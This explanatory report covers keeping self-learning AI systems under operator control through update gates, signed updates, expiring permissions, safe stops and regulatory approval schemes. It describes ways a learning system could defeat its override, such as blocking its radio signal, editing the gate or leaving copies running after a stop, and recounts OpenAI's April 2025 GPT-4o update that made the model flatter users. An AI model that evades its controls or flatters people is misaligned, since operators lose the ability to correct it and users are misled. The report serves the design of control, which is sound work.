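# Keeping a self-learning AI system controllable by tying its updates to a remote override

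## What is a system that learns on its own, and what would the override control?

A learning system is one whose behaviour changes with experience after people start using it. Most software, such as a payroll program, does the same thing on its thousandth run as on its first unless a programmer issues a new version. A learning system may do something on Thursday that nobody saw in Monday's tests. This is awkward for its operator, the person or organisation entitled to direct, change and stop it, because the system in use is no longer quite the one that passed the tests.

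One proposal for dealing with this lets the system keep learning, but no change takes effect until the operator allows it. The operator controls the system through a remote override, which can refuse or reverse a change, or pause or stop the system, whatever the system would otherwise do. A kill switch is the simplest kind of override because it can only stop the system. The proposal includes more controls because a manager with only a kill switch would have to either tolerate a robot's bad habit or stop using the robot.

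Suppose a company runs 1,000 fairly ordinary robots in a dozen warehouses. The robots fetch and stack parcels, and as they work they learn things like which grip drops the fewest boxes and which aisle jams at noon. A small team supervises them over a network from an office in another city, so for most of the robots, there is nobody nearby who could switch them off by hand.

### Weights, training and deployment

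A modern AI system is built around a model, and numbers called weights determine how the model behaves. Training sets these weights. The developer gives the model examples or lets it try things, and a procedure adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the results. In reinforcement learning, the system learns from rewards which actions to take. For example, a robot scores a point for each parcel it delivers undamaged, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions that earned points more likely. Deployment is when the developer or operator puts the trained model into use.

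The idea of a system that learns on its own is older than the terms now used for it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described programs that played checkers by giving numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and the pieces' freedom to move, then choosing the move with the best total. The learning version periodically stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games, and worked out which weighting would have fitted the wins better than the losses. It then resumed play with the new weights. According to Wiener, such a machine could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of this.

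A system is locked if the developer stops adjusting its weights at release and nothing else in it accumulates experience. It is adaptive if the adjusting continues during use. Regulators who approve such products care a good deal about the difference. Locked systems also change whenever the developer ships a new version, so the two kinds differ in who starts a change and whether anyone reviews it before it takes effect. The checkers program, for example, changed its weighting between games without anyone's approval.

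An update is any lasting change to what the system will do, whether it is in the weights, the memory, the tools or the program code. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models that keep learning, uses persistence to distinguish updates from other computation. A model can search through options or compare several draft answers before it replies, which may improve the reply, but usually the system is the same afterwards. A robot that computes for longer at a blocked corner has not updated anything unless it stores the detour for next time.

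### Four places where learning can sit

An operator who wants to approve every change to a self-learning system now has at least four places to watch. Older research on continual learning, as Hou and colleagues describe it, assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, is stored in the weights, and proceeds by small mathematical corrections to those weights. Under those assumptions, an operator could check every change by checking the weights, but the assumptions no longer hold.

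The weights are still the first of them. Developers keep revising deployed models in successive versions, and researchers have methods, called test-time training, that adjust a model while it is in use. But the survey catalogues methods, so it is poor evidence that many products on the market rewrite their own weights as they run. It does give a good reason to inspect weight changes, whoever makes them, because training on a new task can damage what a model learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark called TRACE, on which training on one task after another eroded instruction-following and safety behaviour as well as general ability. In the warehouse, a round of training on faster packing could make the robots less cautious around people while every packing score went up.

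A system can also learn by storing information in memory, without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an experiment in which the weights of an agent (a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) stayed frozen while an external memory collected verdicts on its past work and later corrections. With the model Mistral Large, the agent's success rate on a single attempt was 2.6 times that of a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed store of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The agent was experimental, not a product in use, but the size of the gain suggests that memory is not a minor factor compared with the weights.

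Agents can also share a memory. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026) describes G-Memory, a store for teams of agents that adds new interactions and distilled lessons after each task, so the team's behaviour changes while the underlying models stay the same. If the fleet has such a store, one robot's note that the floor by dock 6 is slippery will slow down every robot in the building the next morning, even if the note is wrong.

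The third place where learning can happen is the equipment around the model. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) calls this the harness: the standing instructions, accumulated memory, libraries of reusable skills and the control code that ties these together. An agent can revise all of it based on the results of its own tasks, using few resources and with immediate effect. Such agents have improved substantially on benchmarks with a single, unchanging kind of task, but according to the paper, it was still an open question whether they keep learning well when the tasks keep changing. In the fleet, the planning software might learn this way by writing a short script that reorders the picking queue.

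Some systems learn in more than one of these places. SkillRL, another of the systems in *Rethinking Experience Utilization*, writes new skills after failed attempts and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model that uses them, and the skills and the model adapt to each other. To undo a bad lesson, an operator may have to remove it from both.

The last place is a successor, which a system that never alters itself can still shape by writing the training code, choosing the data or grading the results. AI companies now rely on this heavily. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and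 development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are the company's own, and its own models did the rating for the second. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have reached an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a human to step in.

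### Turing, Wiener and the off switch

The idea of controlling an intelligent machine by cutting its power is about as old as the computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on BBC radio in May 1951, Turing asked where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. He briefly mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way of keeping the machines subservient. He did not argue that this would fail, only that people would still feel humbled as a species. He also expected that programming a machine to think would be much like teaching, and warned listeners that they should not always expect to know what the computer was going to do.

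Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more worried. He wrote of a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". He meant that the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before it has finished, not that it would resist them. They may have a working switch but learn too late that they should use it. In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

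Even a fleet of slow robots can do a lot of faulty work before its supervisors respond. If a bad update reaches all 1,000 robots at once and the supervisors need five minutes to notice and understand the problem, the robots will together have done more than 80 hours of faulty work before anyone intervenes.

Wiener came near the other worry when he compared machines to slaves. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." But he did not explain how a machine would come to resist its switch. He advised being quite sure, before starting such a machine, that the purpose put into it is the one people really want. Tying updates to an override is meant to keep mistakes reversible when the operator gets that purpose wrong or learning pulls the system away from it.

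### Three conditions

For the proposal to work, three things have to be true at once.

1. The operator's command gets through. A refusal, a reversal, a pause or a stop reaches the system and takes effect while it can still make a difference.
2. Every change passes the gate. The update gate is a checkpoint that an update must pass before it takes effect, and it has to stand in front of all four places where learning can sit.
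3. The system leaves the mechanism intact. It does not disable the override, damage it or find a way around it, whether on purpose or as a side effect of something else.

The first condition covers several kinds of command. A rollback returns the system to an earlier, stored version. An interruption temporarily overrides the system's choice of action, as when a supervisor steers a robot around a fallen pallet and then returns it to autonomous operation. A stop must leave the system in a safe state, meaning one in which stopping does no harm. A robot that cuts its motors while holding a crate above someone has followed the command but still injures the person. Some designs also use an expiring permission to run or update, which lapses unless the operator renews it, so the system halts without a stop command if the operator does nothing.

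The second condition does not guarantee the third, even though every change must pass the gate and the operator could refuse one that altered the override. First, a robot can defeat the override without updating anything, for instance by parking where the steel racking blocks its radio signal. Second, the gate is itself a mechanism, usually software, and a system capable of self-modification, meaning changes to its own program, goals or weights, may be able to change the gate. This second problem is the main objection to the whole proposal. Engineers can try to meet it by placing the gate out of the system's reach, or by making the system corrigible, that is, disposed to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by its operator.

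International standards already contain part of this scheme. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), describes controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller, either a human or another external agent, intervene in its functioning. Under this specification, controllability is achievable if the system can represent its states to the controller well enough to be controlled, and can accept and execute the controller's instructions to move from one state to another.

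The second of these is very close to the requirement that the operator's command gets through. The other is the information that Wiener's factory owner lacked. Without it a gate is of little use, because nobody can sensibly approve a change they cannot see. The specification also defines an "out of control state", in which a system is unsafe and cannot listen for instructions or carry them out. The causes listed include an interrupted connection, a security breach and "system defection".

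Neither condition requires the system to leave its controls alone. ISO/IEC address this through the architecture, treating a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the AI work and an external one that provides the control. That is a reasonable way to describe a locked system. But in the robot fleet, the planning software writes scripts that run on the same computers as the update gate, so somebody has to make sure the two systems are still separate after each change.

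## How does an override tied to updates work?

The simplest way to keep the two systems separate is to make every change on a copy. Suppose the fleet's planning software finds that robots can take corners faster if they first tilt tall cartons backwards. It writes a short script for the tilt, and a round of training adjusts the grip weights so that the cartons don't slip. A gate prevents the robots from using these changes at once, as they otherwise would. The script and the new weights instead form a candidate, a changed version that is kept alongside the running system and controls no robots until the operator approves it.

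### One update, from candidate to fleet

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol of this kind for software agents that rewrite their own code. A candidate version runs in quarantine while other parties collect evidence about it. It may report on its own performance, but that report cannot authorize its use. The agents cannot edit the permission records or the component that allows actions. Approval covers the whole package, including code, skills and settings, so the warehouse operator would approve the script and the weights together. This matters because the tilt may be harmless with the new grip but dangerous with the old one.

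The candidate is then tested, first in simulation and then with a few robots in a closed-off aisle. Zhu and Wang require evidence from a source that the candidate does not control. They look at who ultimately controls each certifier, because otherwise a system could set up three certifiers under different names and approve itself three times. Their rule cannot make a weak test strong, and their proofs do not cover the quality of the evaluator's judgement.

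If the candidate passes, the operator signs it and installs it on, say, 10 robots. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a single step transfers authority from the old version to the new one. If this took two steps, a crash between them could leave both versions of the planning software active, and they might send robots toward each other in the same aisle.

How long the team should watch those 10 robots depends on how rare a fault it hopes to catch. Suppose the tilt makes a robot drop a carton at random, on average once in every 1,000 hours of work. Ten robots running around the clock work 240 hours a day, so the team has only a 21% chance of seeing a drop on the first day. For a 95% chance, it needs about 3,000 robot-hours, or twelve and a half days. With 100 robots it would need only 30 hours, but then 100 robots would have the fault. If the team had installed the update everywhere at once, the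 fleet would be dropping about one carton an hour. If the trial goes well, the team extends the update to one warehouse after another; otherwise, it rolls the 10 robots back.

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol on 32 decisions about replacing, splitting, revoking and restoring agents, running each through two implementations. All 64 runs gave the intended answer, with 28 approvals and 36 refusals. The protocol also withstood crashes they triggered at 16 chosen moments. These tests, which the designers ran on their own bookkeeping, show that software can apply the rules consistently, but they provide little evidence of how a gate would perform on a working fleet.

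### Signatures and key holders

When a robot receives the package, it has to check the digital signature to confirm that this is the package the operator approved. To create the signature, the operator's computer reduces the file to a short fingerprint, or hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The computer then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Each robot stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one, so a thief who takes a robot apart cannot sign updates.

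The Update Framework, or TUF, is a published specification for doing this in a way that limits the damage from a stolen key. Work on it began in late 2009, building on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers (the programs that install and update software). TUF divides the signing among four roles:

- **Root** signs the list of keys that robots should trust for every role.
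- **Targets** signs the list of approved files, with their hashes and sizes. It can delegate some files to other signers.
- **Snapshot** signs a record of which versions of those lists belong together. If one team signs scripts and another signs weights, nobody can pass a robot this week's script with last month's weights.
- **Timestamp** signs a short statement, renewed often, that identifies the latest snapshot.

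Each role can have several keys and require signatures from a minimum number of them, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* calls the signature threshold. Suppose the warehouse company gives five people one root key each and sets the threshold at three. A thief would need three keys, and the company could lose two and still sign. A threshold of five would be harder to attack, but one lost key would leave the company unable to sign a new root list.

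The specification advises keeping root keys offline and describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible" if attackers get enough of them. The timestamp key has to stay online because a computer uses it automatically throughout the day, but someone who steals it cannot approve a new file. Uptane, an update standard for vehicles, uses the same roles for the same reason.

To replace root keys, the operator publishes a new root list signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. If the old list required two signatures and the new one requires three, the operator must supply two from the old keys and three from the new. A robot that has spent six months in a repair shop checks each root list it missed against the one before, in order, until it reaches the current keys.

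A file's signature stays valid even after the operator withdraws the file. If the operator withdrew version 41 because it made robots drive too close to people, an attacker or a careless technician could still offer that file to a robot. Under TUF, each robot therefore keeps the version numbers of the signed lists it last accepted and rejects any list with a lower number.

An attacker could also keep sending an old list so that the robot never detects a new fix. The lists therefore expire, and a robot with an expired list reports a problem. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this expiry mechanism "heartbeats" and describes it as the most controversial part of TUF, aimed at a pretty narrow threat. The threat seems more serious when the missing update is the one that keeps robots away from people.

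The operator can still return robots from version 41 to version 40 despite the protection against old versions, because TUF compares the version numbers of the signed lists, not of the files on them. The operator signs a new list with a higher number that points to the old file. Zhu and Wang similarly treat a restored agent as a new generation that needs a new number and a new approval. The agent does not get back any budget it had already spent.

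A rollback is therefore also an update and needs signatures. If the keys are offline and the key holders need two hours to assemble them, the operator needs another way to keep the fleet safe in the meantime, such as pausing it.

TUF has a larger gap for learning systems because it only protects files that a machine downloads. If the planning software writes the tilt script directly onto a robot's computer, the script is never downloaded, so TUF doesn't check it. TUF also leaves installation to other software. A gate for a learning system therefore needs a mechanism on each robot that blocks the use of scripts, memories or weights without a valid signature, and the learning system must not be able to edit that mechanism.

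### Refusing, freezing, rolling back and narrowing

The gate gives the operator several choices besides stopping the fleet.

| Action | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an update | The tilt never reaches the robots | Everything the robots already do |
| Freeze learning | No further update takes effect | Everything learned so far, good or bad |
| Roll back | The robots return to an earlier version | The work, without the lessons learned since |
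| Narrow permissions | The robots may not carry tall cartons, for example | All other work, and learning |
| Pause | The robots hold still, ready to resume | The same version, faults included |
| Stop | The robots reach a safe state and shut down | Nothing runs until someone restarts them |

A freeze does not remove harmful behaviour that the system has already learned, though an operator worried about what the system is learning may try it first. Suppose the robots learned in March to squeeze past people at crossings because they were rewarded for speed, and the update passed the gate because nobody tested for that behaviour. If the operator freezes learning in April, the robots will keep squeezing past people. A strict freeze also prevents the operator from correcting the behaviour, because a correction is itself an update.

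Rolling back helps if the operator can find a version from before the bad lesson and restore it everywhere the lesson is stored. The fleet also loses anything useful it learned after March. If the operator leaves the reward for speed unchanged, the robots will probably learn to squeeze past people again, so it makes sense to freeze learning after the rollback until someone corrects the reward.

Narrowing permissions is quicker when the problem is confined to one kind of work. The operator can bar the robots from crossings, or cap their speed there, without knowing which weights or script caused the problem. But the limit must still hold when the system is copied. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. Each successor stays within the limit on its own, but together they can spend 200. If a warehouse allows five robots at a time in the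 cold store, and the planning software splits into two copies that each apply that limit, ten robots may be in there at once. Zhu and Wang propose dividing the original allowance among the successors.

Copies of an AI agent also make it harder to stop. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave it active elsewhere. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which revoking an agent's authority also cancels every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Zhu and Wang point out that this can miss a sub-agent that was offline during the revocation and later returns with a stored permission that still looks valid. They therefore check every protected action against the current revocation record when the agent attempts it.

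The gate delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose each robot already drops one carton per 1,000 hours, and a candidate update fixes the fault. During a twelve-and-a-half-day trial on 10 robots, the other 990 drop about 297 cartons that the update would have kept them from dropping. The operator can shorten the trial for urgent fixes, but then the most hurriedly written updates get the least testing.

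Some lessons are also out of date by the time anyone approves them. A note that the floor by dock 6 is wet may be useful for an hour, but a gate that takes a day to approve it will do so after the floor has dried. The operator could approve a class of small changes in advance, such as notes that can only make a robot go slower. Most gates used in practice will probably need an exception like this, though it will also let wrong notes through.

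### How a machine should stop

There is more than one way to stop a robot. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its robot arms. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on.

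Category 0 is not always the safest choice. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* explains that a machine without power can keep moving until friction overcomes its inertia. Suppose a loaded robot is travelling at 2 metres per second and has no brakes that clamp when the power fails. If friction slows it by 0.3 metres per second every second, it rolls for almost 7 metres, whereas if its motors slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it stops in 1 metre.

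Loads can also make stopping dangerous. Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023) recommends a category 1 stop, which slows the machine gradually, for loads that could fall over. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a related hazard in hydraulic robots, whose arms can drop on a worker if a line bursts or leaks and loses pressure. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without good reason can injure riders.

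According to Automation World, the American standard NFPA 79 allowed only category 0 for emergency stops until a 2002 revision added category 1. Control Design reports that most emergency stops now use category 1. Category 2 is better suited to a pause, in which a robot holds its crate in the air and waits.

A learned update can change what counts as a safe stop. Before the tilt, a robot could brake in a corner with its carton upright. Now it may have to slow down, level the carton and lower it before cutting the power. A stop routine that worked for the previous version may topple cartons under the new one, so the team has to retest the stop with every candidate that changes how the robots move or carry things.

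### A command that must arrive and a permission that runs out

A stop command works only on the robots it reaches. If it reaches 99% of the 1,000 robots, 10 are still running, and they may well be the faulty ones. An expiring permission does not depend on a command getting through. If it lasts, say, 10 minutes, a robot that receives no renewal in that time brings itself to a safe state. The timer has to be on the robot, perhaps in a chip that the learning software cannot alter.

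In website security, people have chosen expiry because commands were not getting through. A certificate confirms that an encryption key belongs to a website. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. But revocation "doesn't work very well", according to *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* by ISRG, the non-profit behind the issuer Let's Encrypt, and people may go on using a bad certificate until it expires. In January 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that any Let's Encrypt customer could get certificates lasting 160 hours. ISRG had planned to leave the usual addresses for checking revocation out of these certificates.

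According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days, although industry rules will cap lifetimes at 47 days from March 2029. An expired certificate can make a website unavailable, which is a nuisance, but a loaded robot that stops on expiry could block a fire exit.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires both methods. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically when it receives a stop signal and when it detects no validation signal within a specified time. The regulation does not set one time limit for all machines. The drawbacks of different limits can be calculated for the fleet.

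Suppose each robot loses its link twice a day, for an exponentially distributed time averaging 3 minutes. The chance that a break lasts longer than *T* minutes is then e^(−*T*/3), so short breaks are common and long ones are rare. The fleet has 2,000 breaks a day. If each permission lasts *T* minutes and the office renews it every few seconds while the link is up, there will be 2,000 × e^(−*T*/3) needless stops a day.

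| Length of permission | Needless stops across the fleet | Longest run after losing contact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About 378 a day | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | About 71 a day | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | About 5 every two days | 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | About one every 11 days | 30 minutes |

Every 7 minutes added to the permission cuts needless stops roughly tenfold and lets a cut-off robot run only 7 minutes longer. This favours a longer permission if the robots are slow and carry towels. The case for it is weaker if they lift heavy crates near people, because the 10 robots that missed the stop command could together do up to five hours of faulty work in 30 minutes.

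The number of needless stops also depends on how often the office renews permission. If it renewed a 10-minute permission only every 5 minutes, a robot might have just over 5 minutes left when its link failed, and the number would rise from 71 to about 184 a day.

The time lost to a needless stop depends mostly on how the robot restarts. Under this model, a stopped robot waits another 3 minutes on average for its link to return. If the robots then resume by themselves, 71 stops a day lose the fleet about three and a half of its 24,000 daily robot-hours. Control Design's guidance for emergency stops is stricter: someone must reset the device by hand and then give a separate command to restart. If that took a worker 5 minutes each time, 71 stops would take about six hours of staff time a day. The company might let robots resume by themselves after a short loss of contact and require a visit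 after anything that looked like a fault.

The calculation assumes that each break in contact is independent of the others, which may not be true in a real network. If a router fails for 15 minutes in one of the dozen warehouses, about 80 robots lose contact at once. They all stop if their permission lasts 10 minutes, but none stop if it lasts 30. Someone can cause the same stoppage deliberately by jamming the radio.

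If each permission lasts 10 minutes, 1,000 robots need at least 6,000 renewals an hour. That is far too many for a small team to grant by hand, so a computer has to do it. But if the computer renews without conditions, the permission shows only that the link works, and a robot with a bad habit can keep its permission all day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking people to reauthorise too often causes fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants, while asking too rarely leaves outdated authority in force.

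Under the Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machinery that needs a supervisory function must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. The function lets a person receive information and stop the machine remotely. The company could apply a similar condition by having its computer renew permissions every few seconds only while a supervisor is on duty and no alarm is open. The computer could also ask the supervisor once a shift to confirm that the robots should keep running their current version.

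## How are updates to learning systems approved today?

Regulators dealt with products that change after sale long before there were fleets of learning robots. These products include software that reads medical scans, aircraft software, and cars that receive software updates. In most of these cases the learning happens at the manufacturer, on a copy, and people decide when customers get the result. Regulators have largely put off the harder case of products that keep learning by themselves while people use them. AI companies mostly run their own approval processes, and one has published a frank account of approving a bad update.

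### Medical devices

A manufacturer needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device, and generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This process works for a device that changes every few years, but badly for software that improves whenever somebody retrains it on data from more patients, because each retraining could need another application.

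In December 2022, Congress created a legal way around this, called the predetermined change control plan. When a manufacturer applies for permission to sell a device, it describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without asking again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the FDA wants a plan to include, and the August 2025 edition keeps the same three-part structure.

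Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung disease in CT scans, and wants to retrain it twice a year. The first part of its plan, the description of modifications, lists the changes it intends to make. The FDA wants this list to be short and the changes to be specific and testable, so "improve the model" would probably be too vague. The company also has to state how often it will make changes, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or the software itself will implement each change.

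The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver it to users. The company has to fix the pass mark in advance so that it can't retrain first and then choose a test that the new version happens to pass. The test data must never have been used to train the model, and it should generally come from different hospitals. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company's tests deal with the risks. For example, a version that finds more disease in older patients might raise more false alarms in younger ones.

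For this imaginary product, the FDA's guidance would sort changes roughly as follows.

| Change | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more scans of the same kind to raise accuracy | Yes |
| Accept scans from another make of scanner | Yes |
| Add the patient's age as an input | Possibly, as a limited new input |
| Recommend the software for a particular group of its existing patients, after retraining on more data from them | Possibly |
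| Look for a different disease | No, because this changes what the device is for |
| Change the plan itself | Generally no; the FDA expects to review the new plan |

The last row is the most useful for the robot fleet. A plan in effect sets the gate's rules, and the manufacturer can't change them alone. The warehouse company could write a plan that lets it retrain the grip weights every month on new kinds of carton. The plan wouldn't list the tilt script, so the script would go to a person for review, and the planning software would have no authority to add tilting to the list.

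If the company departs from the plan by skipping a step or releasing a version that missed the pass mark, the FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and could seize it or go to court. These penalties are a reasonable way to control a manufacturer, which keeps records and has money to lose, but they would not deter the software itself.

A long run of small updates could still take a device far from the version that the FDA reviewed. The agency's clearance process partly addresses this. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, they must compare theirs with the version from before any changes under that plan. When a manufacturer next applies for clearance of its own updated device, the FDA asks for a summary of the changes made under the plan but doesn't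 intend to review again whether each one was adequate. Once the FDA clears that application, new devices can be compared with the updated version.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a locked software device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The update was made under a plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the old one for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. Before releasing the new version, the developers also had to check that it did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

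Few manufacturers have taken up the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, and Innolitics, a consultancy, reports 30 of 295 in 2025. Those two years add up to 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the researchers can't all have been counting the same thing. For the second quarter of 2026, Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) lists 12 of 86 devices whose records refer to a plan. Depending on the count, roughly one in 20 to one in six recent devices has a plan. The share of all AI-enabled devices must be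 lower, since the FDA authorised the first plan only in 2023, and *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations between 1995 and June 2026.

The public also can't always see what a plan allows. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 72% of the plans Dabek and colleagues examined showed all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. The FDA may well have seen the parts that are missing from the public record a hospital relies on.

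Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" but don't claim to know the reason. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) suggests a plausible one, which is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative devices often can't foresee them. This limit is more serious for a system that learns on its own, because the operator wants it to learn things nobody thought of in advance.

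In principle, a plan can cover a device that updates itself. The FDA includes automatic updates, which it also calls continuous learning, and suggests that manufacturers define limits on how far such updates can go. But it promises only to consider these plans, and recommends discussing them with the agency first. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, describes marketed devices as "generally locked after authorization", so an authorised device that learns in use would be unusual, though some may exist. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) warns that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

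China's regulator is stricter and does not allow adaptive learning in devices while they are in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. It normally treats any change of algorithm as major, which means the change needs a new review. If the manufacturer has only added training data, the change is major when it makes a statistically significant difference to performance, even if performance improves. Under the EU's AI Act, providers do not need a new assessment for changes they defined beforehand, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The proposed reform of the EU's medical device rules would introduce plans like the FDA's.

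The model in a locked device slowly becomes less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and patients change. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture this gradual decline, because the decline doesn't count as a reportable event. Checking updates before they are installed can catch a bad new version, but it does nothing about an old version that has become less accurate.

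### Aircraft and cars

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes more sharply between locked systems, which it calls learned AI, and adaptive ones, which it calls learning AI. One product of machine learning already in aviation is ACAS X, the latest standard for collision avoidance, whose designers used the technique to develop its risk models.

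A manufacturer of learned AI may record data from real flights, retrain the model and send out a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance, the work of showing that its risks are acceptable. The FAA accepts that this limits how often manufacturers can update. It doesn't offer a way around the limit comparable to the FDA's plans, but it wants the effort of checking a revision to be proportional.

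The FAA finds even learned AI hard to approve. Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a design back to a requirement to explain why it is there. Nobody can do this for a neural network with thousands of weights. In 2024 the agency thought that methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, "with focused and deliberate research". In the meantime it wants companies to gain experience where less is at stake, such as in experimental aircraft and small drones. A warehouse company could do the same by trying a new kind of learning on slow robots that carry towels.

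Learning AI poses a further problem because nobody can check each version of a system that changes in flight. The FAA would have to approve the way the system learns, and perhaps also monitor its performance or recertify it at intervals. The agency made learning AI a lower priority and expected the subject to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, until after the middle of 2027. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency made a similar choice in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval.

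The FAA also says that AI is a tool and that the people who design and maintain it are accountable for what it does, unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. This is easy to apply to a locked system. But if an autopilot rewrote part of itself in flight, its designer would be accountable for a version that no designer had seen. An update gate would at least require someone to sign off on each version.

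Cars change more often than aircraft. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU and Japan among other places, requires manufacturers to get approval for their whole software update process. An authority checks that the manufacturer can identify the software in each vehicle, keeps records, and works out whether an update affects anything the vehicle's original approval covers. The resulting certificate lasts three years. The manufacturer can send out many updates on its own judgement, but it has to go back to the authority if an update affects an approved feature, such as the brakes.

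The regulation also has rules for updates sent over the air. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state. The manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during an installation if doing so would be unsafe. Owners must receive information about an update before it goes ahead. These would all be sensible rules for the robots. But the regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades the software, so, like The Update Framework, it offers little protection against scripts that a machine writes for itself.

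### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies usually approve their own updates. GPT-4o was a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. In late April 2025 it released an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

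OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for being correct, safe and helpful, among other things. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

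OpenAI then reviewed the candidate fairly thoroughly. It ran the model on test questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and they seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

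None of the tests that could block the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. Research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, had not yet become part of the release process. The update had good numbers, but a few testers had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released it anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

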